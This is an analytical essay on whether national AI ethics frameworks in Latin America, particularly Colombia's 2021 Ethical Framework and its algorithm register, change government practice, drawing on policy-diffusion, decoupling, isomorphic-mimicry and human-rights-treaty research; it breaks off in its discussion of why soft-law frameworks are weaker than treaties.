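# Do national AI ethics frameworks in middle-income countries change anything? The evidence from Latin America

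## What the frameworks are and where they came from

An AI ethics framework is a government document, usually not legally binding, that sets out principles for artificial intelligence, such as fairness or transparency. Some governments publish the principles separately, and others include them in a broader national AI strategy or policy. Mexico issued the first AI strategy in Latin America in March 2018. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay have since drafted or adopted similar documents.

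Most of these documents share their vocabulary with two international texts. One comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries that agree on common standards for economic policy. The other comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In places, Latin American governments promised little, which matters when judging whether they kept their promises.

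### The OECD Principles

Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. Its first half contains five principles for anyone who builds, deploys or operates an AI system:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for law, human rights and democracy, with fairness and privacy counted among them
- transparency and explainability
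- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Transparency is among the more concrete of the five. Operators should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, explain in plain terms what data and logic led to a result, and give anyone the system harms enough information to challenge it. But operators are expected to give the plain explanation only "where feasible and useful".

The second half recommends that governments invest in research, support an ecosystem of data and computing, adapt their policies and regulation, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with other countries. These five recommendations specify very little. On regulation, for example, governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their existing rules to encourage innovation and competition in trustworthy AI. The recommendations don't set rules for how the state buys AI, require it to list the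 systems it already runs, or provide for a regulator. A government could fund a research centre and a training programme and fairly claim to follow much of the text.

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. On 3 May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, environmental sustainability, and the ability of humans to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm. Latin American documents from before 2024 are therefore based on the original text, which lacked these passages.

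Five Latin American countries outside the OECD signed its AI Principles on the first day: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Chile and Mexico signed as members, and both appear in Digital Policy Alert's list of signatories. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. In its report to its Council on the first five years, the OECD (2024) counted eight non-member adherents as of December 2023, and Uruguay was not one of them. By the May 2024 revision, the OECD (2024) put the total number of adherents at 47, including the European Union.

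### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted its own recommendation on 23 November 2021. Member states adopt a UNESCO recommendation together at the conference rather than signing or ratifying it individually, so all seven countries, including Uruguay, accepted this one on the same day. Some governments then took a further step at home. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its tracker of AI rules, dates Argentina's adoption of the UNESCO principles to June 2023.

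UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is much longer and more demanding than the OECD's. It sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, which range from data and gender to health. It says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. People should know when an algorithm informed a decision about them, be able to get the reasons if the decision affects their rights, and be able to take their case to a named member of staff with the power to correct it. States should develop audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers. The first policy area is ethical impact assessment, a study of a system's likely harms.

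UNESCO's members also addressed the position of poorer countries in their text, which the OECD's ministers had barely done. In the preamble, they say that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate" and express concern that local knowledge and values are lost as a result.

### Soft law

Both texts are what lawyers call soft law, official guidance that nobody can be sanctioned for ignoring. The OECD describes its recommendations as "not legally binding", but it also calls them a political commitment and expects governments to do their best to follow them. UNESCO's members recommended that states apply its text "on a voluntary basis". Most of the national documents are also soft law.

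*The Colombian case*, by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio, gives three reasonable arguments for soft law: it is simpler to make than binding rules, it is easier to adapt as the technology changes, and organisations are less afraid to use AI when they face no penalties. The lack of penalties is also the obvious weakness. The paper acknowledges the risk of what is usually called "ethics washing", in which principles multiply while bad practices continue.

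A binding alternative does exist. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union, has opened a treaty on AI to countries around the world, and Uruguay was the first in Latin America to sign it. (Signature is a first step; a state takes on the obligations when it ratifies.)

### The national documents

Mexico was early to adopt an AI strategy, in 2018. The government issued a set of AI principles and a risk assessment tool alongside it, according to the review in *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, which the OECD prepared with CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. A new administration took office that December, and officials who had worked on the strategy reported that much of the country's digital government work then stopped. The reviewers asked the Mexican government whether the strategy was still in force and could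 not get an answer.

Colombia, by contrast, has kept producing documents. The main ones are called CONPES, after the council that sets national economic and social policy. CONPES 3975 of November 2019 covered digital transformation and AI together, and the Presidency's Ethical Framework followed in March 2021, according to Universidad Externado (2025). The science ministry then presented a roadmap (MinCiencias, 2024), and the council adopted a full national AI policy with ethics and governance as the first of its six parts (CONPES, 2025). The technology ministry, MinTIC, has also issued a guide for public bodies, *Uso responsable de la IA*, whose references again include the OECD and UNESCO texts.

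| Date | Country or region | Document |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Mexico | National AI strategy, with AI principles and a risk assessment tool |
| 2019 | Argentina | National AI Plan |
| November 2019 | Colombia | CONPES 3975, policy on digital transformation and AI |
| 2019–20 | Uruguay | AI strategy for the public administration |
| March 2021 | Colombia | Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence |
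| May 2021 | Peru | Draft national AI strategy |
| 2021 | Brazil | Brazilian AI Strategy |
| 2021 | Chile | National AI policy and Action Plan |
| June 2023 | Argentina | Non-binding principles from the UNESCO text |
| October 2023 | Region | Santiago summit on the ethics of AI |
| February 2024 | Colombia | AI roadmap of the science ministry |
| August 2024 | Region | Cartagena Declaration |
| October 2024 | Region | Montevideo Declaration |
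| 2024 | Uruguay | National AI Strategy 2024–2030 |
| February 2025 | Colombia | CONPES 4144, national AI policy |
| June 2026 | Region | Santo Domingo Declaration |

Peru is a partial exception to the soft-law pattern because its Congress also passed an AI law in 2023. Uruguay's first strategy dealt only with the state's own use of AI, while the OECD's entry on its second, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025), describes a plan for the whole of society.

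The national texts overlap heavily with the OECD's five AI principles. An OECD annex pairs Latin American instruments with each principle. Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay have an entry under all five, Chile under four, and Peru's draft under three. This overlap alone does not prove that the national texts derive from the OECD's. Mexico's principles are fourteen months older than the OECD's and drew on Canadian models. Uruguay, with entries under all five, was not an adherent to the OECD principles in 2023.

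### The regional declarations

Since 2023, governments have also made joint commitments. The OECD's page on the *Declaración de Montevideo* dates the first ministerial summit on the ethics of AI to October 2023, in Santiago. The summit led to a regional working group. In August 2024, ministers and senior officials from seventeen countries signed a declaration in Cartagena. The OECD's entry on the *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance* (2026) lists all seven countries in this comparison except Mexico among the signatories. They agreed to share good practices, promote AI in Spanish and Portuguese, and coordinate their positions in international forums. A second summit followed in Montevideo in October 2024, and the process produced a first joint roadmap for 2024–2025.

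The third summit met in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. According to the OECD's entry on the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), governments approved a new roadmap for 2026–2027, made the working group permanent and agreed to hold annual summits. They presented the roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. The concrete outputs are a group of disinformation specialists, an incident-response playbook, an online course, a data infrastructure standard, and studies and workshops. These may well be useful, but a government could deliver them all without changing any system it runs.

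Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work in the region, told the science news service SciDev.Net that the number of documents matters less than how many countries turn the commitments into concrete policy (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, 2026).

### What such a document contains: Colombia's framework of 2021

Colombia's Ethical Framework is a good example because it goes further than most. Muñoz and his co-authors described it as the only policy document in the region at the time with concrete tools for putting principles into practice. They are not neutral, since Guío drafted the framework and Muñoz reviewed the draft, but their description of its contents is detailed.

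It has nine principles: transparency and explanation, privacy, human control of an AI system's decisions, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the prevalence of children's rights, and social benefit. Each applies to the data, the algorithm and the practices of the people who use it. Most of this is similar to the OECD text, but the separate principle on children's rights is an exception.

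The tools, of which Muñoz and colleagues count eight, are the more original part. A public body should assess its algorithms against the principles, clean its data to limit prejudice and error, explain its systems in terms people can follow, and check that each use is legitimate. It should also identify and manage ethical risks, adopt an internal code of conduct, and carry out privacy impact assessments. The eighth tool is a public register of algorithms, modelled on those in Amsterdam and Helsinki but covering a whole country. Each entry would describe the project, how it uses AI, its ethical risks and how the agency is addressing them, and the safeguards against discrimination, and would say whom to contact.

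Agencies face no penalty for staying out of the register. Its designers relied on reputation, expecting that once projects were public, agencies would compete to look responsible and citizens would send in questions and complaints. This is plausible, but it requires people to read the register and agencies to fill it in, which those with something to hide have the most reason not to do.

The discussion draft by Guío Español (2020), *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, was for both the public and private sectors. Guío Español explained that because the framework had to suit everyone, it would propose mechanisms without specifying who should carry them out or how, leaving each organisation to decide. The draft also presented ethics as a first step that would disrupt innovation less than regulation and build up evidence for later rules. Bogotá's health department, the Secretaría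 Distrital de Salud, in its note *Marco ético para la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2023), describes the final version as a guide of recommendations and suggestions for public bodies.

### Which countries are middle-income

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person. The upper-middle-income group currently runs from $4,636 to $14,375 a year, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). It includes Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the Dominican Republic, the host of the 2026 summit. Chile, Uruguay and Costa Rica are high-income. The latest annual update moved six countries up a group, none of them in Latin America (World Bank, *Who moves up and why*, 2026).

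Chile and Uruguay are therefore comparisons rather than cases. They have similar documents and more money per person to carry them out. If a lack of staff and skills stalled a framework in Colombia, we would expect Chile and Uruguay to have done better with theirs. If they did no better, the explanation lies elsewhere. Colombia does have shortages. Universidad Externado reports in its summary of the 2025 policy that 36% of households have no internet access, fewer than a quarter of graduates come from science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the country ranks 53rd of 193 on an index of governments' readiness for AI.

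### Adoption, implementation and effect

People who argue about whether these frameworks "work" often mean different things by the word. They may mean adoption, which is publishing a framework; implementation, which is carrying out what it contains; or effect, which is a change in conduct that would not have happened without the framework.

The algorithm register illustrates the difference between adoption, implementation and effect. Colombia adopted the idea when the Presidency published the framework. The register would be implemented if it existed and ministries entered their systems in it. It would have an effect if a ministry disclosed a system it would otherwise have kept quiet about, or repaired or dropped one because the entry would look bad. A full register could still have no effect if agencies listed only what they had already made public or what another law forced them to disclose.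 Effects are the hardest of the three to establish because doing so requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the policy.

The frameworks may have given officials, regulators and developers standards and tools that they went on to use, so that governments bought, disclosed and policed AI differently than they otherwise would have. Or governments may have adopted the frameworks mainly to look well governed to their peers and to international organisations, and carried on much as before. Governments would have published many documents in either case, so the number of documents cannot show which explanation is right.

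## Why governments adopt one another's policies

When several governments adopt the same kind of policy within a few years, they may have influenced one another or reached the same answer separately. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" only when one government's choice made the same choice more likely elsewhere.

A government's reason for copying an ethics framework also affects whether it tries to use it. A government that copied one because it had seen it work abroad probably meant to use it, but if the aim was to look respectable, publishing the framework may have been enough.

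### Four mechanisms

*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) sorts the explanations into four types: learning, competition, coercion and social construction, which most writers call emulation.

A government learns when it uses other countries' experience to judge what a policy will do. *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?* (Meseguer and Gilardi 2009) distinguishes two kinds of learner. Collecting information takes effort for both, but a "bounded" learner also struggles to interpret it, relies on mental shortcuts, and tends to give too much weight to a nearby country's success.

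Fully rational learning seems to be rare. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, concluding a book of studies on the spread of markets and democracy, judged that it demands more information and better inference than governments can manage. In one of those studies, described by Meseguer and Gilardi, Lee and Strang tested for it using public employment in 26 OECD countries from 1980 to 1997. A government learning from the evidence would have considered the results of both cutting and expanding the public workforce. Instead, governments responded when countries that had cut theirs grew faster, but ignored good results in countries that had expanded theirs.

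Officials could learn how to write a framework of AI principles, but they had hardly any evidence of whether one worked. Colombia issued CONPES 3975 six months after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, too soon for anyone to know whether such principles changed how people built or bought AI.

Under competition, a government copies its rivals' policies because it fears losing investment or trade if it does not, whether or not it thinks the policies are good. In the same book, Swank found that the American tax reform of 1986 pushed other rich countries to cut taxes on capital, especially those with well-established right-wing governments. Taxes directly affect returns, and investors can compare rates across countries. An ethics framework has no such direct effect, though a government might hope that it reassures investors or improves the country's place in a ranking. Competition more plausibly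 explains the parts of an AI strategy that offer subsidies and training.

Coercion means that a powerful country or organisation imposes a policy on a government, usually by threatening sanctions or attaching conditions to aid. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO can punish a country for ignoring its AI text. The prospect of OECD membership is closer to an incentive than to coercion, but it does give a country a reason to sign OECD texts whatever it thinks of AI. Colombia and Costa Rica both signed before they became members.

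Emulation means adopting a policy to gain legitimacy and status. The government knows that respected peers consider the policy proper, but may know nothing about its results. For example, many states set up agencies to support and regulate science when they had almost no scientists, as Weyland (2009) notes in *Institutional Change in Latin America*, drawing on work by the political scientist Martha Finnemore.

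If these accounts are right, each mechanism should leave different traces:

| Mechanism | Dates | Texts | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | A delay long enough for results to appear abroad | Evaluations of other countries' policies, including failures, and changes that respond to them | Money to run the policy |
| Competition | Soon after a trade or investment rival adopts | Comparisons with rivals, appeals to investors | Tax breaks and subsidies |
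| Coercion | Soon after a loan agreement or a formal demand | The conditions of the lender or organisation | Outside money that depends on adoption |
| Emulation | Soon after a summit, a declaration or adoption by admired peers | International vocabulary with little local detail | Little or nothing for carrying the policy out |

None of these traces is decisive. A government may have learned carefully and still have no money. The mechanisms also overlap, as Meseguer and Gilardi point out. Bounded learners and emulators both look to prestigious countries, the learners for information and the emulators for the prestige itself. International organisations can persuade governments as well as impose policies on them. A national AI strategy that repeatedly cites the OECD could therefore come from a ministry that trusted the OECD's expertise or wanted its approval.

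Sociologists had already studied the more general question of why organisations of all kinds grow alike. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from bodies on which an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy others that seem to know what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training and contacts bring the same idea of good practice to every job.

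Coercive pressure closely matches coercion in the later scheme, while mimetic pressure covers both bounded learning and emulation. Normative pressure is a useful addition because it covers the people who carry a policy from place to place. DiMaggio and Powell deliberately left out competition, arguing that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive marketplace as the main force making organisations alike.

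### How Chile's pension system spread

The best-documented case in Latin America concerns pensions. In 1981 Chile replaced its public system, in which workers paid for current pensioners, with individual savings accounts in private funds. Nine other Latin American countries later introduced private funds inspired by Chile's, and three more passed laws to do so but stalled in carrying them out. The political scientist Kurt Weyland studied the decisions in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru by interviewing the policymakers and reading their documents.

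In *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform*, Weyland explains the spread of pension privatisation by three mental shortcuts that psychologists had found in experiments. One is availability, the tendency to give vivid information too much weight. Helga Salinas, the budget director of Bolivia's finance ministry, was looking for a way to contain rising pension costs when she heard José Piñera, the former minister who had privatised Chile's system, at a business conference, and the idea "clicked". In El Salvador, the Inter-American Development Bank had funded a project to make modest changes to the public system, but a Chilean consultant on the project promoted privatisation instead. In Peru, Chilean advisers helped write a plan for a presidential candidate who lost. A congressman from the losing side proposed it anyway and brought in Piñera, who persuaded the winner, Alberto Fujimori.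 A competing European design received almost no attention in the region.

Another shortcut is representativeness, which leads people to draw broad conclusions from small samples. Chile's private funds earned high returns in their first years, and the economy grew strongly from 1985. Officials elsewhere concluded that the model was inherently better and had caused the boom.

Anchoring, the remaining shortcut, is the tendency to stay close to a starting point. Reform teams often copied their first drafts from Chile, and later changes mostly kept the private funds at the centre. Bolivia and El Salvador stayed especially close to Chile's model, although few of their workers had formal jobs and their underdeveloped capital markets gave the funds little to invest in.

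Countries with more pension expertise copied less. Experienced specialists in Costa Rica and Brazil considered more evidence and knew their own systems well. Costa Rica kept its public system and added a limited layer of individual accounts, while Brazil rejected privatisation. In Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru, general economists ran the reforms and relied on Chilean consultants. High staff turnover made this worse, because officials who expected to leave soon had to act quickly to achieve anything. Peru fits the pattern less neatly than Weyland suggests, since Fujimori decided at the last minute to keep the public system open as an alternative. Still, if the same pattern holds for AI, the closest copies should appear where ministries have the fewest specialists.

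Many writers had blamed the World Bank for the wave of pension privatisation, with some reason, since it lent Latin American countries more than $3 billion for pension reform between 1992 and 2004. Weyland (2006), in *External Pressures and International Norms in Latin American Pension Reform*, tests this explanation mainly by examining whether the Bank and other international lenders could impose their wishes on each of the five countries, and finds that they mostly could not. The Bank put the most pressure on Costa Rica and Brazil, which changed least, because governments that already wanted to privatise did not need pressure.

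Even Bolivia, which depended on aid, could refuse the lenders. They wanted it to spend the proceeds from selling state companies on the cost of moving to the new pension system. The president instead put the money into a fund for all Bolivians, which paid everyone over 65 $248 a year.

The dates support the same conclusion. Serious interest in privatisation arose in eight countries between 1989 and 1991, before the World Bank became heavily involved in 1992 and published its main study in 1994.

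Weyland also found that borrowers had requested some of the lenders' conditions. Bolivian reformers asked bank officials, "Póngame esta condición, por favor" ("please impose this condition on me"), so they could use it against politicians at home. Peru's economy minister did the same to win over Fujimori. A condition in a loan agreement is therefore weak evidence of coercion until we know who asked for it. The same caution applies when an international organisation recommends that a country write an AI strategy.

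Weyland also rejects emulation as an explanation. Governments had real deficits, and the World Bank mostly made practical arguments about money. In Costa Rica, reformers avoided talk of individual responsibility and stressed how well their plan fitted the old principle of solidarity.

The dates are strong evidence against the World Bank as the originator, because they do not depend on anyone's memory. The accounts of ideas that suddenly "clicked" are weaker evidence, because Weyland collected many of them a decade or more after the events, from people who had led the reforms and might prefer a story of discovery to one of pressure. Meseguer and Gilardi add that Weyland chose a policy that spread explosively within one region, which makes it hard to generalise. They also note that several countries later adjusted their systems after looking at Latvia and Sweden, as a rational learner would,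 so the shortcuts may describe only the first few years.

Weyland's research on health reform is a closer match for AI ethics. Health reform spread much less than pension privatisation because there was no single clear model to copy, so governments took general principles from abroad instead. AI ethics frameworks also consist mainly of principles, with few tested institutions behind them.

Weyland attributes Bolivia's public deficit, about 4% of GDP from 1998, to the country's pension reform, whereas a government can publish an AI ethics framework for almost nothing. The government therefore does not need to believe that the framework will work, which makes emulation more plausible for AI frameworks than it was for pensions.

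### From an international norm to a national policy

The standard account of how a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, spreads among states is Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which describes three stages. In the first, emergence, committed campaigners persuade an initial group of states to adopt the norm, usually with the help of an international organisation. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the second stage, a cascade, begins once about a third of states have adopted it. Other governments then adopt the norm for legitimacy and esteem, even if nobody at home is asking for it. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm becomes part of law, professional training and office routine, until people follow it without much thought.

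A norm can cascade from government to government without being internalised, which would produce many AI strategies but very little change in what procurement officers do. The dates of national documents are a better guide to which stage a norm has reached than the number of signatures on international texts, because most governments accepted each text on the day it was adopted, leaving no gradual sequence to observe.

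Amitav Acharya objected that accounts of this kind treat local governments as pupils who either accept a good global idea or resist it. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), he studied ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Its members accepted an outside proposal for regional security talks after reshaping it to suit their habit of informal consultation. They rejected proposals that would have weakened their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. Acharya calls this reshaping localisation. It is more likely when respected insiders champion the outside idea and can attach it to something that already exists.

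The separate principle on children's rights in Colombia's Ethical Framework may be a sign of localisation. Colombia's constitution already provides that the rights of children prevail over those of others, so the drafters were probably connecting an international list of principles to a domestic rule. This is some evidence that they thought about what they were adopting, but it isn't evidence that anyone applied the principle.

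In *Learning from Abroad* (2000), David Dolowitz and David Marsh define policy transfer, in essence, as using knowledge about policies in one place to make policy in another. They include politicians, civil servants, pressure groups, companies, think tanks, consultants and international organisations among those who transfer policies. These actors may transfer a goal, a specific instrument, a whole institution or just a warning about what to avoid. Dolowitz and Marsh also distinguish four degrees of transfer. A government can copy a policy outright, take the idea behind it without the details (which they call "emulation"), combine several models, or use a foreign policy only as inspiration.

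Dolowitz and Marsh give three reasons why a transferred policy may fail:

- **Uninformed transfer:** the borrower does not know enough about how the policy works in its original setting.
- **Incomplete transfer:** the borrower leaves out something that made the policy work.
- **Inappropriate transfer:** the borrower overlooks differences in the economy, politics or institutions of the two places.

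Colombia's plan for a public register of algorithms carried all three risks. Amsterdam and Helsinki had launched their registers only in 2020, so there was little experience to study when the Presidency published the Ethical Framework in March 2021. Both were also city registers, which only had to collect entries from the city's own departments.

Weyland finds that when Latin American governments import over-ambitious models, the new formal institution commonly becomes a façade, and older informal practices continue behind it. Organisational researchers call a lasting gap between formal rules and practice "decoupling", and use "isomorphic mimicry" to mean copying the form of a capable institution without its abilities. But Weyland also allows that an ambitious model can prompt officials to work harder to make it succeed. A government's motive for adopting a policy therefore does not determine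 the policy's later effects. For example, a conscientious official might use an ethics framework to stop a bad project even if a minister published it for show.

### Why similar documents do not prove diffusion

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper that compared customs across hundreds of societies. He asked how many of the societies had copied one another, since those that had were not separate pieces of evidence. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, start from the usual definition of diffusion as a process in which policy choices depend on one another. Researchers can overlook copying, but they can just as easily see two similar policies and wrongly assume that one government copied the other.

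Governments can also end up with similar documents without copying each other. Two governments may face the same problem, such as an automated benefits system that nobody can explain, and settle on the same remedy. They may use the same words because those are the standard terms in the field. It would have been difficult to write AI principles in 2021 without mentioning transparency, fairness and accountability. Or both may have borrowed from the OECD rather than from each other.

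Similarity between two governments' registers of AI systems does not necessarily mean that countries in the same region copied each other. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, checked which of 23 kinds of information each register has fields for. They scored each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields they share by the number that appear in either, so identical registers would score 1. The average was 0.53. Chile's and Colombia's registers were the most alike, at 0.85, but Mexico's scored 0.83 against a collection that covers public bodies in Europe. Some resemblance is unavoidable, since every register needs the name of a system and of the organisation responsible for it.

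Das and Guha also tested whether registers that appeared around the same time were more alike, which a wave of copying might produce. Pairs that appeared within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and pairs further apart averaged 0.504. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.184). The test included only 16 registers, so it could have missed a real effect and doesn't rule out copying.

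They argue that to show borrowing, researchers need evidence of a relationship between the adopters: a template that one took from the other, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or records of how officials made their design choices. Weyland had this kind of evidence for pensions, including the consultants' names. For AI frameworks, the equivalent would be drafts, contracts, acknowledgements and interviews with the drafters. Shared wording also helps if it is unusual. Two documents with the same odd definition or mistranslation almost certainly have a common source, whereas a shared promise of "transparency" is very weak evidence of one.

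Dates can also rule out a source. The OECD's principles can't have been the source of Mexico's, which came first. Even when a government did have contact with a source, the contact may not have determined its policy. Salinas was looking for a way to cut Bolivia's pension costs before he heard Piñera speak, and might have found another way. To establish diffusion, a researcher has to show that the contact happened and that the government would probably have chosen differently without it.

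## How to tell a symbolic framework from one with effects

After a government publishes a framework, its officials can ignore it, comply only in form, or act on it. Sociologists have explained how an organisation can keep a policy on paper for years without following it. Scholars of human rights treaties have asked whether insincere promises can eventually constrain the governments that made them. Both lines of research help to identify which later events are evidence that a framework had an effect.

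### How a policy can stay on paper

The older theory of organisations held that they acquire departments, plans and procedures because these coordinate work efficiently. Yet researchers kept finding organisations whose staff broke the rules and whose managers left decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered an explanation that runs roughly as follows:

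1. An organisation needs the support of outsiders, such as funders, regulators and the public, as well as good results.
2. Outsiders give their support partly because the organisation has the features they expect of a proper one, whether or not those features improve its work.
3. The expected features are general, the work is particular, and some of the features conflict with one another. Following them to the letter would disrupt the work.
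4. In many fields outsiders cannot easily judge the results. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to inspect what a school has done for a graduate.
5. The organisation therefore does best if it keeps the features on display and lets its staff work as they see fit.

Meyer and Rowan call the separation of an organization's formal rules from its practice "decoupling." Its signs are vague goals, missing data on results, and inspections that have become a formality. Outsiders tend to accept credentials at face value because that is easier than checking them. A no-smoking sign, for example, protects a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

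Most of this fits AI ethics frameworks well. Publishing one earns a government some credit abroad, and hardly anyone outside a ministry can see whether the ministry treats people fairly when it uses an algorithm. The third premise fits less well, because a framework that requires nothing specific cannot disrupt anyone's work, and officials have no need to keep it separate from their daily work. The gap between policy and practice becomes visible only when a framework contains a definite task, such as entering a system in a public register.

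Meyer and Rowan illustrated their argument with examples and proposed ways to test it, but did not carry out the tests. They argued that people who publicly profess commitment to a policy often feel obliged to make things work out of public view, so they did not regard ceremony as fraud.

### Policies carried out to no end

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that a gap between means and ends has become more common than the gap between policy and practice, and matters more. In a means-ends gap, the organisation carries out the policy, but it is unclear how the policy serves the organisation's purpose. The result is more internal bureaucracy, constant reform and resources diverted from the main work. For example, a ministry could complete an impact assessment for every algorithm without changing which systems it buys.

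India's school reforms illustrate this. In 1996 researchers found that 48% of teachers were absent from the rural government schools they surveyed. The government responded in 2001 with a national programme that paid for buildings, hiring and training, and it carried out much of the plan. When the researchers returned in 2008, enrolment was up and many buildings were better, but their preliminary figure for teacher absence was still 48%.

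Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both gaps by interviewing the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of these charities, 93 had a strategic plan, and leaders described 80 of the plans in enough detail to classify. The researchers judged that 24 of the 80 had no effect on daily work; some directors could not find the document or called it a doorstop. In 49 charities, planning had become part of the routine.

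Leaders at 71 of the 80 charities gave an opportunistic reason for starting to plan, typically that a funder wanted to see a plan, though many gave other reasons too. At least 40 charities must have both had such a reason and made planning routine, so a poor motive did not prevent implementation. It is less clear whether the planning did any good, because Bromley and colleagues relied on directors' accounts and did not measure results for the charities' clients.

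The interviews also show why an unused plan is weak evidence of insincerity. The leader of an infertility support group had enjoyed making its plan, but then found that the group could not afford to hire the people the plan required. "They were just fantasies," she said. An outsider who sees an unused plan cannot tell whether the organisation lacked the money or never meant to act.

The same ambiguity affects AI. Muñoz and colleagues give five reasons why principles are not put into practice: disagreement about what ethical AI is, opaque systems, poor contact between policymakers and developers, too little training in ethics, and a lack of practical tools and accountability. All five could apply to a government that sincerely intends to follow its principles.

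### Isomorphic mimicry

Development researchers have studied the same problem in states that cannot carry out their own policies. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) argue that public bodies in these states can copy the form of working institutions without their function, and so hide that they do not work. They call this isomorphic mimicry.

Pritchett and colleagues argue that a public body can win support by delivering results or by resembling bodies that deliver them elsewhere. Aid agencies unintentionally encourage resemblance, because they can count new laws and training sessions at the end of the year, while better administration is slow and hard to measure. The agencies then expect a new institution to do more than it can manage, which Pritchett and colleagues call "premature load bearing". When the institution fails, the obvious remedies are a better policy,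 more training or more money, but these may not change how it works.

In Solomon Islands, an international mission built a courthouse and a jail for millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

Mozambique's budget reforms are useful for studying AI frameworks because assessors scored formal changes and actual practice separately. The country had new finance laws and a modern information system, and on the donors' standard assessment it ranked behind only South Africa and Mauritius in Africa. It averaged a B on indicators of formal change but a C on those of what officials did. Ministry officials explained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

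This is a milder failure than the theory might suggest, since a C still indicates some function and money did move through Mozambique's system more efficiently than before. Pritchett and colleagues also chose cases they knew well, mostly in states much weaker than the larger Latin American ones. They accept that copying works when a problem has a standard technical solution, such as a vaccine. Governments may be able to copy a software contract clause in the same way, but not the work of checking whether the supplier has honoured it, which takes staff with time, skill and the authority to refuse payment.

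### When empty promises come to bind

Human rights treaties offer the best evidence on what happens after governments make promises they may not intend to keep. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) studied 153 states between 1976 and 1999. It scored each government yearly from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression), mainly using the US State Department's annual reports. It also counted how many of six UN human rights treaties each government had ratified, and how many international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had members among its citizens. The model controlled for past repression, income, trade, democracy and population.

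Governments that had ratified more treaties tended to be more repressive, other things being equal. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratification can give a government legitimacy, which makes it harder for others to press for more. Iraq, for instance, had ratified five of the six treaties by 1994, when Amnesty International reported extreme repression affecting the whole population.

The negative result is fragile. In the main model, the coefficient for treaties was −0.069. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, it shrank to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant, though that version also omitted each state's past record, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They also could not tell whether ratification made matters worse or whether governments ratified while repression was already growing. It is safer to conclude that they found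 no sign that ratification by itself improved conduct.

Membership in international NGOs, by contrast, was associated with less repression in every version of the model. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui conclude that the treaties helped make human rights a standard that governments could not openly reject, and that campaigners then used it against those governments. This is the "paradox of empty promises" in the paper's subtitle.

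The statistics support only part of this explanation. The model estimates the effects of treaties and NGOs separately, so it does not show that campaigners achieved more where a government had ratified a treaty. Repression may also account for some of the estimated NGO effect, since repressive governments make it hard for citizens to join international organisations.

The political scientist Beth Simmons was more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Such research is difficult mainly because governments choose whether to ratify treaties, and the ones that do may already differ from the rest. Simmons tried to get around this by using influences on ratification that should not affect rights directly, such as the difficulty of a country's ratification procedure. The method depends on that assumption. She found that treaties did improve conduct, most clearly in countries that were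 neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Stable democracies had less to change, and in autocracies people could rarely organise or win in court.

Simmons describes three ways in which a treaty can bind a government that did not take it seriously:

- It puts an issue on the national agenda. Officials who already wanted a reform can now present it as a promise the government has made.
- It gives people something to use in court, provided that judges are independent enough to rule against the state.
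- It encourages people to organise, because they learn that they have a recognised claim and a better chance of success.

### Why AI frameworks are weaker than treaties

The comparison with treaties fails in several respects, mostly because AI ethics frameworks are soft law. Legislatures often vote on a treaty before a state ratifies it, whereas a ministry can publish a framework without anyone else's approval and can usually withdraw it just as easily.

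A framework is also unlikely to have much effect through the courts. A judge might still use one to interpret a law that does bind, such as a constitutional right to privacy, but most of the ruling's force would then come from the law.

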